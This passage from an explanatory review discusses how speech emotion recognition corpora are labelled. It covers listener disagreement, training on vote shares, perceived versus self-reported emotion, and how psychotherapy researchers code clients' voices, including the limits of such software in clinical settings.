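| Fearful | 59% | 73% | 77% | 79% |
| Disgusted | 50% | 54% | 89% | 88% |
| Sad | 34% | 62% | 56% | 81% |
| Happy | 29% | 44% | 80% | 84% |

Listeners identified normal-intensity sadness by voice in only about a third of their answers, and normal-intensity happiness in even fewer. The clips are still labeled with those emotions, so a model trained on them learns to call a voice "sad" when most people would not. The model may be detecting a real cue that listeners miss, or it may be learning the habits of 24 actors. Livingstone and Russo publish the ratings for every clip, so researchers can select only the clear examples.

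A model's score can change considerably depending on whether the label is the emotion the actor was told to express or the one listeners chose most often. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) compares the two on Emozionalmente, a corpus of acted speech. The best model for the intended emotion had an average recall of 0.825, compared with 0.746 for the best model for the listeners' most common choice. RAVDESS labels also record the intended emotion, so a score on them may likewise overstate how well a model can predict what people hear.

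### Discarded clips

Researchers who use IEMOCAP usually leave out the turns in which no label wins the vote. Chou (2024), in *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition*, calculated that this removes 25% of the turns if a label needs more votes than any other, and 31% if it needs more than half of all votes. Outvoted labels are also dropped, so even the milder rule discards 46% of the votes that the students cast. For MSP-Podcast, the two rules remove 20% and 45% of the clips. Researchers who study emotion in text follow the same practice, according to *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026).

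Dropping disputed clips from a training set wastes data, and dropping them from a test set makes the test easier, because models tend to misclassify the clips that listeners disagreed on. Chou tested this on IEMOCAP with models trained only on clear-majority turns. One model's F-score, averaged over emotions, was 0.35 on other clear-majority turns and 0.26 on turns where the winning emotion had the most votes but no more than half. A standard test would include both kinds of turn because each has a winning emotion, but it cannot score tied turns.

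Software in a clinic could not leave out the utterances that listeners disagree about. If listeners disagreed about a quarter of a patient's utterances, as they did with the IEMOCAP turns, a benchmark score would apply only to the other three quarters. The share they disagree about might be larger, given that people agree less about mild emotion, as Juslin and colleagues found with spontaneous speech.

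### Training on the spread of votes

The alternative is to keep every clip and use the vote shares as the target. For "What?", the target would be one third each for happiness, surprise and excitement. Training usually minimizes a penalty called cross-entropy, −Σ y log p, where y is an emotion's target share, p is the probability the model gives it, and the sum is over all emotions. The penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match the target shares. Using votes therefore trains the model to reproduce the split among listeners, whereas a single label, with y set to 1 for the winner and 0 for the rest, trains it to give the winner a probability of 1.

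Chou compared training on vote shares with training on single labels, using six sets of labels from four corpora. When the test set included every clip, vote shares did better in 17 of 18 comparisons. More than one emotion could be correct in that test, which may favour models that spread their probabilities. But on IEMOCAP, vote shares also did better in the conventional test, which includes only turns with a clear majority and has one right answer for each. A model trained in the standard way, on majority labels alone, had an F-score of 0.27, compared with 0.39 for one trained on the vote shares of all turns.

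Results were less favourable on MSP-Podcast, the only one of the four corpora with spontaneous speech. On clips with a clear majority, the best model was trained on single labels with tied clips removed and had an F-score of 0.26, compared with 0.20 for the model trained on vote shares from all clips. The vote-share model also did worse when the test included every clip, at 0.36 against 0.40. In a separate experiment on the same corpus, Chou gave each method a training set of the same size. Training on a sample of all clips then gave a slightly better score on the full test than training on a sample without ties, at 0.387 against 0.380. These differences are too small and inconsistent to be strong evidence for either method.

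Chou also trained models on the vote shares with a different penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They scored far worse on the full IEMOCAP test, at 0.33 compared with 0.46 for cross-entropy. In its usual form, this penalty differs from cross-entropy only by an amount that doesn't depend on the model, so the two should produce much the same model. The gap may come from how the software applied the penalty.

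Two papers from one group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology report newer results. In *AmbER²*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the sound and transcripts of the usual four-emotion version of IEMOCAP. They measured the distance between the model's probabilities and the listeners' votes, with 0 meaning a perfect match. Compared with a standard training method, theirs reduced this distance from 0.216 to 0.193 and raised accuracy from 65.4% to 68.3%. A 2025 system that gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash a few examples in its instructions had a distance of 0.35 and an accuracy of 48%. Using vote shares may not explain all of the improvement, because the new method also changes how the model combines sound with text.

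On MSP-Podcast, the same method again reduced the distance between the model's predictions and the votes, from 0.368 to 0.328, and accuracy rose from 47.3% to 52.0%. But the F-score, weighted by how common each emotion is, fell from 0.552 to 0.445. Matching the full spread of listeners' votes is a different task from predicting their most common choice, and improving a model at one can make it worse at the other in some respects.

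The group's second paper, *SHALA-LLM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), applies the idea to an audio language model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The group had the model write out a probability for each emotion, and compared rewarding it for coming close to the listeners' votes with rewarding it for the majority label. On MSP-Podcast, majority-label training raised accuracy from the untrained model's 42% to 49%, but lowered the F-score, averaged equally over emotions, from 0.27 to 0.23, as you would expect if the model had learned to favour common emotions. Training on the votes gave an accuracy of about 50% and an F-score of 0.30.

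Their formula multiplies the reward by a measure of how divided the vote was. That measure is zero for a unanimous clip, so the reward is zero whatever the model answers. Unanimous clips therefore drop out of training, which is the reverse of the usual practice.

All of this depends on having the individual votes, which few corpora release. Zhang and colleagues could score models against vote shares on only five of their 35 corpora. The five include IEMOCAP but not MELD, so a researcher who downloads MELD cannot tell a unanimous "anger" label from a disputed one.

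### Ambiguous clips or careless raters?

Vote shares are a sensible training target only if a split vote contains information about the clip. The model would be learning noise if the split came from tired students clicking on the wrong emotion.

Larsen, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing*, argue that disagreement between listeners often reflects real ambiguity, which majority voting hides. They would replace emotion names with continuous scales. In IEMOCAP, they found that turns labelled "happy" vary widely in activation and dominance, so the name covers quite different ways of speaking. They grant that names are easier to use and act on. Scales would not end the disagreement, since IEMOCAP's activation ratings are only modestly consistent.

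*Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) reports relabelling samples from MELD and EmoryNLP, another corpus of *Friends* dialogue. Each line had five labels, including the original. Agreement was low, which the paper attributes to many lines having several plausible readings. That may well be right, but careless raters would also produce low agreement.

The pattern of the disagreements is better evidence that they weren't just careless mistakes. Students who clicked at random would have confused anger with happiness about as often as with frustration. In IEMOCAP, 17% of the votes on turns labelled anger were for frustration, and almost none were for happiness. The same pool of six students also agreed more on the improvised scenes (kappa 0.34) than on the plays (0.20), and it is hard to see why they would have been so much more careless with the plays.

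Livingstone and Russo tested this more directly by asking 72 other students to label 102 clips, take a 20-minute break and label the same clips again. For speech, the students' agreement with their own earlier answers had a kappa of 0.70 at normal intensity and 0.76 at strong intensity, compared with 0.53 and 0.62 between different students in the main study. Some may have remembered their first answers, but people this consistent are not guessing, and much of the disagreement between students must come from lasting differences in how they hear a voice or use the emotion names.

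Those differences can be large. Chou counted how often individual IEMOCAP students used each of four labels. One student chose neutral for 8% of their labels and happiness for 50%, while another chose neutral for 53% and happiness for 24%. The two did not label exactly the same turns, but each labelled about 6,000, so differences between the turns are unlikely to explain the whole gap. A turn's label can therefore depend on which three of the six students labelled it. To make use of these differences, Chou trained a separate model on each of five raters and combined them with models of the group's votes. The combined model's average recall on the consensus labels was 61.5%, compared with 57.5% for a model trained on those labels alone.

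Some apparent disagreement comes from how people record their answers. In the data behind *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), one rater labelled only 184 of 1,677 items, and missing answers caused a substantial part of the disagreement. The paper recommends keeping "no emotion", "unclear" and a missing answer separate. Some raters are also careless, especially when strangers are paid to label clips online. According to Chou, the makers of MSP-Podcast excluded raters whose agreement stayed low and paused the work when agreement dropped too far. Such checks remove careless raters, but they can also remove a careful rater who consistently hears something that others do not.

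Ambiguity therefore seems to explain a good part of the split votes, along with personal habit and some error. But three votes measure ambiguity poorly. Suppose that 60% of all possible viewers would hear a turn as anger and 40% as frustration. A majority of three viewers chosen at random would pick anger 65% of the time and frustration the other 35%. When each viewer gives one answer, the share of votes for anger can only be zero, one third, two thirds or one, so it can't equal 60%. These errors partly cancel out across thousands of turns, which may be why models can learn from the votes in IEMOCAP, but the vote share for any single turn is a crude estimate. MSP-Podcast gives a somewhat finer one because it has at least five raters per clip.

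## Whose emotion the label describes

Even a unanimous vote records only what viewers perceived. A patient who is frightened of an operation may try to sound calm for her husband's sake and come across to the doctor as irritated. A program that answers "irritated" is then right if its labels describe perceived emotion, but wrong if they describe felt or intended emotion.

RAVDESS labels record intended emotion, while IEMOCAP and MELD labels record perceived emotion. None of the three records felt emotion. The RAVDESS actors tried to experience each emotion, but their clips would have the same labels even if they had felt nothing. In MELD, it is unclear whether a label for felt emotion would describe the actor or the character.

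### The lens model

Scherer (2003), in *Vocal communication of emotion*, traces the path from speaker to listener with a "lens model" adapted from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. An emotion changes the speaker's breathing, voice production and articulation, which changes measurable features of the sound, such as its frequency. Scherer calls these features distal cues because they are remote from the listener. The sound travels to the listener, whose hearing turns it into proximal cues, such as perceived pitch. The listener infers an emotion from these proximal cues.

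A listener can misjudge a speaker's emotion for several reasons. The emotion may not affect the voice reliably, or noise and distance may distort the vocal cues before they reach the listener. The listener may also hear everything correctly but draw the wrong conclusion, because of inexperience or a mistaken stereotype.

Scherer found an example of a mistaken stereotype in an earlier study of personality. He recorded German and American men in simulated jury discussions and collected personality ratings from the men themselves and from people who knew them. Listeners then judged the men's personalities from recordings in which the words were unintelligible. They recognised extroversion, because extroverted men did sound different and the listeners relied on the right cues. Most listeners also thought men with resonant, warm, low-pitched voices were emotionally stable, but pitch had no relation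 to stability in these men.

Listeners can therefore agree with one another and still be wrong about the speaker. A high kappa would not reveal the error, and a program trained on the listeners' judgments would learn it. Personality differs from emotion, however, and Scherer noted in 2003 that nobody had yet tested the complete model on emotions.

### Actors and outside raters in IEMOCAP

Six of IEMOCAP's ten actors labelled their own improvised turns, using the same software and list of emotions as the student raters. Busso and colleagues report that the actors chose the majority label 60% of the time, compared with 79% for the students. The actors' rates ranged from 44% to 79%, and one actress matched the majority label slightly more often than the students who rated her.

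The comparison favours the students because their votes determined the majority label. When each student picks one emotion, at least two of the three must match any majority label. The actors had no vote, so they could score zero. The comparison also excludes turns on which the students reached no agreement.

Busso and Narayanan (2008), in *The expression and perception of emotions*, therefore stopped using the majority label as the standard. They compared each rater with all the others, measuring how much the rater's votes added to the overall disagreement. Their measure was entropy:

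H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of votes for each emotion. Entropy is zero for a unanimous vote and rises as the votes spread out. In their example, half of the votes are for happiness, a quarter for excitement and a quarter for surprise, which gives an entropy of 1.5. If these votes came from four people and a fifth chose happiness, entropy would fall to 1.37. If the fifth chose sadness instead, it would rise to 1.92.

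Adding an actor's votes raised entropy by 0.215 on average, compared with 0.113 for a student's, a statistically significant difference. Only one student, who labelled just 56 turns, raised it more than any of the actors did. Kappa fell every time Busso and Narayanan added an actor, by 0.022 on average, but rose for four of the six students. The mismatch is therefore not just a product of the scoring, although its effect on kappa is small.

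Part of the mismatch comes from the list of emotions. The actors chose "other" for 9.6% of turns and the students for 1.4%. The actors also typed descriptions such as "irritation", "curious", "shocked" and "emphatic". *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) also reports that participants in customer-service dialogues sometimes indicated that the right label for their own emotion was missing, but outside annotators never did. Agreement between participants and annotators was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.21 (like kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

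Actors and outside raters agreed more when they rated emotion on scales than when they named it. When Busso and Narayanan compared ratings of valence, activation and dominance, the actors' ratings differed from the outside raters' no more than the outside raters' differed from one another. However, the actors used the ends of the scales more often. For example, they gave the lowest or highest valence rating to 20.4% of turns, compared with 12.5% for the outside raters.

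Busso and Narayanan also found that turns the actors called angry or happy had more extreme ratings than turns the students gave those names. They conclude that actors apply an emotion name only when the emotion is stronger. But each actor supplied both the name and the ratings, while one group of outsiders supplied the names and another supplied the ratings. One person's names and ratings are likely to match more closely than those from two groups, which could produce the same pattern.

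It is also uncertain what the actors' labels describe. Busso and Narayanan assume that these labels are closer to the intended emotion than the students' labels are, and they acknowledge that this assumption limits their conclusions. The actors knew how the team had set up the recordings, so an actor who had played the angry airline passenger might choose "anger" because he remembered the brief, even if he had enjoyed playing the scene. The study is good evidence that performers and viewers label the same speech differently, but it provides little evidence about felt emotion.

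### Predicting what speakers report

A better test would use people who were not acting. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on listeners' ratings of podcast speech from MSP-Podcast and tested them on speakers' ratings of themselves. One test set was MuSE, which has 273 unscripted monologues of about two minutes each, whose speakers rated their own valence and activation immediately afterwards. The other was 2,411 IEMOCAP turns with the actors' own ratings.

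They measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC):

CCC = 2ρσ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)

In this formula, ρ is the ordinary correlation between two sets of ratings, μ₁ and μ₂ are their averages, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations, which measure spread. The coefficient is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Unlike ordinary correlation, it falls if one set is consistently higher than the other or more spread out. The table gives results for a model that used only sound.

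| Ratings | Listeners and speakers | Model and listeners | Model and speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSE, activation | −0.04 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| MuSE, valence | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| IEMOCAP, activation | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| IEMOCAP, valence | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

On MuSE, the model predicted listeners' ratings of a speaker's excitement moderately well, but its predictions had almost no relation to the speakers' own ratings. The listeners' ratings had no relation to the speakers' either, so the model is not the main problem. Valence was somewhat easier to predict. Models that used the transcript predicted listeners' valence ratings well (0.62 to 0.64) and speakers' ratings about half as well (0.31 to 0.32).

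Some of the gap could arise because listeners rated segments of about 12 seconds, while each speaker gave one rating for the whole monologue. However, averaging the listeners' ratings over a monologue raised their agreement with speakers on valence only to 0.35, and did not improve agreement on activation.

The gap was much smaller on IEMOCAP. El-Tawil and colleagues suggest that timing explains this, because IEMOCAP's actors rated themselves after watching the recordings, which put them partly in the position of an outside observer. Timing may not be the whole explanation, since the two corpora also differ in other ways, such as IEMOCAP's use of acting. A patient's report of how they feel during a consultation is more like the MuSE ratings, which the models predicted badly.

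Further training on the IEMOCAP actors' self-ratings did not solve the problem. It reduced the sound model's valence score on MuSE from 0.26 to 0.04. El-Tawil and colleagues say this is probably because the IEMOCAP speech is acted. For models that used the transcript, the further training raised one score slightly and lowered another.

The most encouraging result is that a language model, gpt-oss-20B, agreed more closely with speakers about valence when they talked about things that mattered to them. The model scored each transcript from 1 to 5 for personal significance, considering, for instance, whether the speaker was describing something real or hypothetical, and then predicted valence. On MuSE, its agreement with speakers was 0.80 at the highest level of significance and 0.49 at the next, but close to zero at the two lowest. On IEMOCAP, it was 0.70 and 0.65 at the two highest levels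 and about 0.25 at the two lowest. Patients often talk about things that matter a great deal to them, so this could be good news for clinical use.

One reason for caution is that the 273 MuSE monologues are spread over five levels, so the groups may be small. No experts scored significance, although the researchers checked a tenth of the scores for obvious errors. Significant events are also more likely to be very pleasant or very unpleasant, and extreme cases are easier to tell apart. El-Tawil and colleagues report that significance and valence were almost uncorrelated, but the correlation can be zero even if both very good and very bad events score high on significance. The score also depends on the transcript, so a patient who makes light of a frightening symptom might get a low one.

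The emotion in a speaker's words may not be the speaker's own. In *Semantic Differentiation in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Guo, Francoeur and colleagues, 2025), 97 students watched film clips, then spent 30 seconds describing the scene that had affected them most and how it made them feel. Each clip was meant to evoke a particular emotion, and the students rated what they had actually felt, often several emotions at once. After one clip chosen to evoke disgust, a student reported fear, sadness and surprise as well.

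The researchers used GPT-4o to separate descriptions of the film from reactions to it in each transcript. The descriptions better predicted the emotion the film was meant to evoke, and the reactions better predicted what the student had felt. Models that used only sound did much worse than those that used transcripts. A program that reads a patient's account of an accident could similarly report how frightening the accident was, rather than how the patient feels about it now.

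### The dispute over emotional expressions

How far these gaps can close depends partly on whether each emotion has its own recognisable expression, and scientists disagree about this. Most of the argument has been about faces.

Basic emotion theory, associated with the psychologist Paul Ekman, holds that happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise exist in all cultures and that people everywhere can recognise their facial expressions. According to the summary in *From seeing to showing*, a 2026 review, the theory treats more complex emotions as combinations of these. It allows for variation, for example when people suppress an expression or follow "display rules", social conventions about what to show. The label lists of IEMOCAP, MELD and RAVDESS all include these six emotions.

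Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) argue in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* that the evidence does not support reading emotions from faces in this way. They examined more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*. In one analysis they cite, which combined 76 studies with 4,487 participants, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% across the six emotions. That is more often than chance, but it means a person who feels angry usually doesn't scowl.

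Most studies also do not report how often people make an expression without feeling the emotion linked to it, so it is hard to know what an observer can infer from a scowl or a smile. In one study of 55 winning judo fighters, only eight smiled in the way psychologists associate with genuine happiness, and all eight were interacting with other people at the time.

Barrett and colleagues argue that common research methods exaggerate agreement. People label posed faces fairly consistently when they choose from a short list, but much less consistently when they use their own words. Posed faces also match the expected expressions more closely than spontaneous faces do, though even skilled actors do not always produce those expressions. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed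 scenarios and found moderately reliable expressions for only three of 13 emotions: fear, happiness and surprise.

*Mapping the Passions*, by Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and two colleagues in the same journal issue, argues instead for moving beyond the six emotions that have dominated the debate. *Semantic Space Theory*, a later paper by Keltner, Cowen and Jeffrey Brooks, describes more than 20 kinds of emotion, which often blend and have no sharp boundaries. It also argues that concepts such as "anger" matter more in recognising emotion than valence and arousal do. Barrett and colleagues are unconvinced by longer lists because they think the research behind those lists has the same weaknesses.

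The results for faces may not apply to voices. In the Western studies that Scherer compared, people recognised joy from the face 95% of the time and from the voice 57% of the time. For disgust, the figures were 80% and 31%. Overall, listeners identified acted emotions from the voice 55% to 65% of the time, five or six times as often as they would by guessing. In another study, listeners from nine countries identified emotions in German actors' voices with 66% accuracy, though they did worse the less their own language resembled German. People from different cultures can therefore recognise some emotional information in voices. But these studies used actors and usually gave listeners a list, so some of the objections to the research on faces apply to them too.

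On the basic emotion view, a listener's label for a voice is an imperfect reading of a real, distinct state. More raters and cleaner recordings should make it more accurate, unless the speaker is hiding the emotion. If Barrett and colleagues are right about voices as well as faces, listeners interpret a voice in context, and a short clip may not contain enough of it. They recommend replacing "emotion recognition" with "emotion perception" or "emotion inference", and "accuracy" with "agreement". On Cowen and Keltner's view, the voice may carry plenty of information, but choosing a single name from a list of seven or eight discards much of it. Longer lists would then be an improvement, as would recording the share of listeners who chose each label.

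The IEMOCAP and MuSE results do not settle the matter. The descriptions that actors typed under "other" suggest that the list was too short, as Cowen and Keltner would expect. Agreement was better on scales than on names, which is harder to reconcile with their claim that names are more basic, but agreement is easier to reach on a scale, where a 4 is close to a 5. MuSE's listeners could judge valence to some extent but could not judge activation. Barrett and colleagues describe a similar pattern in small-scale societies, where people could judge from a face whether someone felt pleasant or unpleasant, but not how aroused they were.

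### When a patient hides a feeling

People learn early to show something other than what they feel, and adults have had more practice at it than children. Barrett and colleagues describe an experiment in which preschool children opened a beautifully wrapped present and found something disappointing, such as broken sunglasses. The children smiled and thanked the adult who gave it to them, though many looked down and slumped their shoulders. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* (2026) argues that whether an emotion has an outward expression depends on the advantages and disadvantages of showing it, and that some emotions, such as envy and regret, seem to have no distinctive facial expression.

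A patient who hides fear or plays down pain weakens the first link in the lens model, between the feeling and the voice. If no trace of fear remains in the voice, no listener or program can detect it from sound alone. A therapist may still notice that the words and the voice don't match, or remember how the patient sounded last week. Raters who hear a single clip have less information and are likely to agree on "neutral".

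This matters more in a clinic than in most other places. A doctor hardly needs software to detect distress in a patient who is crying. The software would be most useful when the doctor has missed something, but other listeners would probably miss it in those cases too.

Perceived emotion is still the right target for some purposes. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors respond to audible distress needs labels for what people can hear. But listeners' labels are a poor substitute for a patient's own account when a psychiatrist wants to know whether the patient feels less sad than last month. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026), which studies social media posts, cites research showing that readers are also poor at judging what writers felt.

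Self-reports have their own problems. As Barrett and colleagues point out, people can have an emotion without being aware of it, and some have alexithymia, difficulty putting emotions into words. The answer may also depend on when someone asks, as the difference between the MuSE and IEMOCAP ratings suggests. And a patient who hides distress from a doctor may also hide it on a questionnaire the doctor will read.

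Researchers cannot check self-reports against physical measurements, because no known measurement reliably identifies a particular emotion. In anger, for instance, the skin's electrical conductance can rise, fall or stay the same. A corpus with both self-reports and listeners' labels would show where the two differed, so that a clinician could ask the patient about those moments, but it would not show which was correct.

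## What clinicians listen for that the categories omit

Psychotherapy researchers have coded patients' voices since the 1960s, and most of their codes describe how someone is speaking rather than name an emotion. For example, a code might record whether a patient seems to be discovering something or repeating a story she has told many times.

### Rice's four client voices

In 1967, the psychologists Rice and Wagstaff sorted clients' speech into four patterns, which became the Client Vocal Quality system. A client with a "focused" voice is turning attention inward. Pascual-Leone and Greenberg (2005), in *Classification of Affective-Meaning States*, describe this voice as "groping toward new meaning", with an uneven pace and sentences that end unexpectedly. An "external" voice sounds more like talking at someone, with plenty of energy, an even pace and regular emphasis. It suggests that the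 client is not experiencing the content afresh. In an "emotional" voice, feeling disrupts the speech, so it breaks, trembles or rises to a shriek. A "limited" voice is thin and low in energy, as if the client were holding back.

To find out whether these patterns showed that therapy was working, Rice and her colleagues compared them with therapists' opinions of how productive each session had been. Several studies have since linked more focused speech to better outcomes. Wiseman and Rice reported in 1989 that the therapist's voice could predict a client's shift into a focused voice. Coders do not always agree on the patterns, and one estimate of their agreement is a kappa of 0.49.

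Speech can differ in these ways and still have the same emotion label. A widow might describe her husband's death in an external voice in the first session and in a focused voice in the fifth. "Sadness" would be a fair label both times, but a therapist would hear the change in voice as progress.

Pascual-Leone and Greenberg's coding manual combines Rice's voice categories with emotion names. The manual comes from research on emotion-focused therapy, in which clients work on painful emotions by experiencing them during the session. Coders consider up to five things: the emotion or the urge that comes with it, its visible expression, the voice, the client's stance, and how specific the client is about the cause.

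This system classes much of what clients call sadness as "global distress", meaning that they are tearful and upset but cannot say what about. Coders class sadness over a recognised loss as grief, and sadness mixed with a sense of being defective as shame. An emotional voice can accompany either global distress or shame, but an external voice is a sign of global distress and a focused voice is a sign of shame. The difference affects treatment because emotion-focused therapists try to find the feeling underneath global distress, but encourage a client to experience shame fully so that another feeling can eventually change it.

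### Vocal Quality Patterns

*Patrones de Cualidad Vocal en Psicoterapia* (Tomicic, Martínez and colleagues, 2011) adapted Rice's approach for Spanish speakers in Chile. The resulting system, Vocal Quality Patterns, has six codes for both patients and therapists. The descriptions below follow a later version in *Discourse-voice regulatory strategies in the psychotherapeutic interaction* (Tomicic, Martínez and colleagues, 2015).

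| Pattern | What the coder hears | Main vocal cues |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Something already known, told without emotional involvement | Loud and fast, with large changes in volume |
| Connected | Speech worked out as it is spoken and directed at the other person | Loud, with steady or rising volume |
| Affirmative | Certainty, as if instructing the listener | Abrupt onset of the voice, steady or rising volume |
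| Reflexive | Speech directed inward, as if to oneself | Quiet and slow, with small changes in volume |
| Emotional-expressive | An audible emotion of any kind | Timbre (how bright or dark the voice sounds) |
| Emotional-restrained | An effort to contain an emotion | Halting pace, long pauses |

Only the last two patterns concern strong emotion, and neither specifies which emotion it is. Joy and rage would both count as emotional-expressive. The system therefore does not distinguish specific emotions as IEMOCAP, MELD and RAVDESS do, but it can record restraint, for which those datasets have no label.

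Coding takes a long time because a coder goes through each episode four times. The coder listens to the whole episode to get used to the voices, listens again to find where a voice changes, chooses a code by overall impression, and then checks it against the vocal cues. Two coders reached a kappa of 0.83 on 516 segments in the 2011 study, and kappa was 0.66 on 4,553 segments in the 2015 study. Both are well above the 0.27 for IEMOCAP and 0.43 for MELD, though the two studies used a version of kappa for two raters.

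Training probably explains much of the difference. The 2011 coders scored only 0.39 to 0.48 in the first three practice episodes, but 0.89 in the sixth, after the team had studied the disagreements and corrected the manual. However, Tomicic and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that they had not yet validated the codes against acoustic measurements. Their first paper describes restrained speech as faster than usual and their second as slower, though both mention its halting pace and long pauses.

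The 2015 study applied the system to 153 episodes from five therapies. In 67 "change episodes", the patient showed a sign of psychological change, and in 86 "rupture episodes", the relationship between patient and therapist was under strain. The researchers coded both what people said and how they said it. When patients stood back and examined their feelings, they most often used a connected voice. The odds of this combination were about eight times as high in change episodes as in rupture episodes, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 19.

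Part of that result may be circular, because the researchers also used what patients said to identify change. The results for patients who presented themselves as weak or needy bear more directly on emotion labels. Their voices were emotional 29% of the time and had the detached "report" quality 23% of the time. Neither combination was reliably more common in one type of episode than the other.

About 18% of all the coded patient speech was emotional, and two-thirds had one of the other four patterns. The rest was overlapping speech or short sounds such as "hmm". A program that only labels emotions would probably classify much of that two-thirds as neutral.

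Audible emotion still matters in therapy. Del Giacco, Anguera and Salcuni (2020), in *The Action of Verbal and Non-verbal Communication in the Therapeutic Alliance Construction*, coded 6,232 speaking turns from 20 sessions with seven students who had depressive symptoms. An emotional tone in the patient's voice was associated with more collaboration with the therapist. One therapist treated all seven students, so the pattern could partly reflect her way of working.

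### Two kinds of anger in therapy recordings

Emotion-focused therapists often ask a client to speak as her inner critic and then answer from another chair, or to address an empty chair as if a parent or partner were sitting in it. They hope to move clients from self-criticism towards self-compassion and self-protection. Self-protection, also called protective or assertive anger, means standing up for one's needs.

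*Acoustic analysis of clients' expression of self-compassion, self-criticism, and self-protection* (Bailey, Halamová and Vráblová, 2024) tested whether these states sound different. The data came from twelve commercially available videos of sessions led by well-known therapists, all with women speaking English. One researcher, a certified emotion-focused therapist, picked out the relevant passages and a second reviewed them. The team removed the therapist's voice, reduced the background noise and measured pitch and loudness with Praat, a standard program for analysing speech. This left about 7 minutes of self-criticism, 12 of self-compassion and 15 of self-protection. For comparison, they used the client's speech from near the start of each session, which they assumed was emotionally neutral.

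Clients were significantly louder when they criticised or protected themselves than when they were compassionate towards themselves. Self-criticism was slightly louder than self-protection, but not significantly so, and pitch did not differ significantly among the three states.

Bailey and colleagues treat self-criticism and self-protection as forms of anger, so a single anger label would cover both, but a therapist wants less of the first and more of the second. Neither pitch nor loudness reliably separated the two. A transcript often would, for example by distinguishing "You always ruin everything" from "I deserved better than that." Self-compassion has no obvious place in any of the three corpora's lists.

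All three states were also quieter on average than the supposedly neutral speech, whereas research on acted speech usually finds that anger is louder than neutral speech. Bailey and colleagues suggest that clients do not express anger as loudly as actors do. But loudness also depends on the microphone, and nobody had set up these recordings for acoustic analysis.

The study is too small to settle much. The list of videos names only eight clients, but the paper reports ten for two of the states, perhaps because it counts some people twice. Not every client expressed every state. The analysis used 274,171 loudness measurements, but measurements taken moments apart from the same voice are not independent evidence. If the researchers also relied on tone of voice to choose the passages, that selection would account for some of the difference they found.

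Differences between clients were larger than differences between states, especially for pitch, where the variance between clients was about 14 times as large. The published variances are far too big for values in hertz, so that ratio may not be reliable. Still, it is plausible that a program will struggle to interpret a client's pitch without knowing how she usually speaks.

### When illness or medication changes the voice

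A voice can sound flat for months. Depression can make speech slow, monotonous and quiet, according to research cited by Del Giacco and colleagues. Lombardo, Esposito and colleagues reviewed 12 studies, most of them on schizophrenia or depression, in *Speech analysis and speech emotion recognition in mental disease* (2025). In one of the studies, 45 people with schizophrenia spoke more slowly and quietly, paused more often and varied their pitch less than 35 healthy people.

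Another study in the review, of 253 people, measured "vowel space", which shrinks when a speaker's vowels become less distinct. It averaged 0.49 in people who screened positive for depression and 0.55 in the others, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations. For post-traumatic stress disorder, the difference was 0.34 standard deviations. These effects are modest. If vowel space follows a bell curve, about a third of people who screened negative for depression have a smaller vowel space than the average person who screened positive.

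Depression also doesn't seem to have a single vocal signature. In a study of 204 older people, prosody best distinguished depressed women from healthy ones, with 77% accuracy. For men, the most useful features were the energy of the voice and its spread across frequencies, with 86% accuracy.

Lombardo and colleagues set out to confirm that speech analysis is effective. They did not combine the results statistically because the studies differed too much, so their review gives no estimate of a typical effect. They also write that people cannot control the speed, energy and pitch variation of their speech, which seems doubtful because the RAVDESS actors do so on cue.

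Medication can also change how patients speak. Antipsychotic drugs can cause stiffness and slowness like those of Parkinson's disease, which may leave the voice quiet and monotonous, and sedatives can slow or slur speech. If a study compares patients who take such drugs with healthy volunteers who do not, it cannot separate the effect of the illness from that of the treatment.

Actors tend to portray sadness with a low, quiet voice, so a model trained on their speech might label a patient with schizophrenia who always speaks that way "sad" throughout a session, even while he describes something he enjoyed. It might also label him "neutral" while he is frightened. Either label would reflect his usual voice rather than his current emotion.

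Comparing patients with themselves avoids some of this. *Intrapersonal and interpersonal vocal affect dynamics* tracked vocal arousal in 279 sessions with 30 clients. Clients and therapists both tended to return to their own baselines, but also to move towards each other's level.

*Dampening versus amplification* analysed 137 sessions with 30 people treated for depression and found better outcomes in sessions where clients moved towards their therapist's level of arousal. This held mainly when the client's arousal was falling overall. But *Vocal Synchrony in Psychotherapy* (2014) found that closer pitch matching between therapist and client was associated with a poorer relationship and greater distress. Arousal and pitch are different measures, which may explain the conflict. A program needs both people's voices to detect either kind of matching, so a label for one person's utterance does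 not record it.

### "I'm fine"

Suppose a therapist asks a patient how he has been since his divorce, and he says "I'm fine" in a flat voice.

Raters using MELD's seven labels would probably label a flat delivery "neutral", or "sadness" if the earlier lines had led them to expect it. IEMOCAP's raters could also choose "frustration" or "other", and could record low activation on its scales, but most researchers would then use only the emotion label with the most votes. RAVDESS also has a "calm" label and marks intensity, but its labels depend on what the actor was asked to portray, so the same flat delivery could be labelled neutral, calm or sad.

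Three patients might each answer "I'm fine." The first has had schizophrenia for years and always speaks in a flat voice, so his therapist would learn little from his tone and would have to ask more questions. The second usually talks fast and makes jokes. If he answered in the same flat voice, his therapist would notice the change and might ask what had happened. The third pauses before "fine", and his voice tightens as though he were trying not to cry. His therapist would notice strong emotion being held back and might wait for him to go on. Raters who heard only these two words from each patient could easily label all three "neutral".

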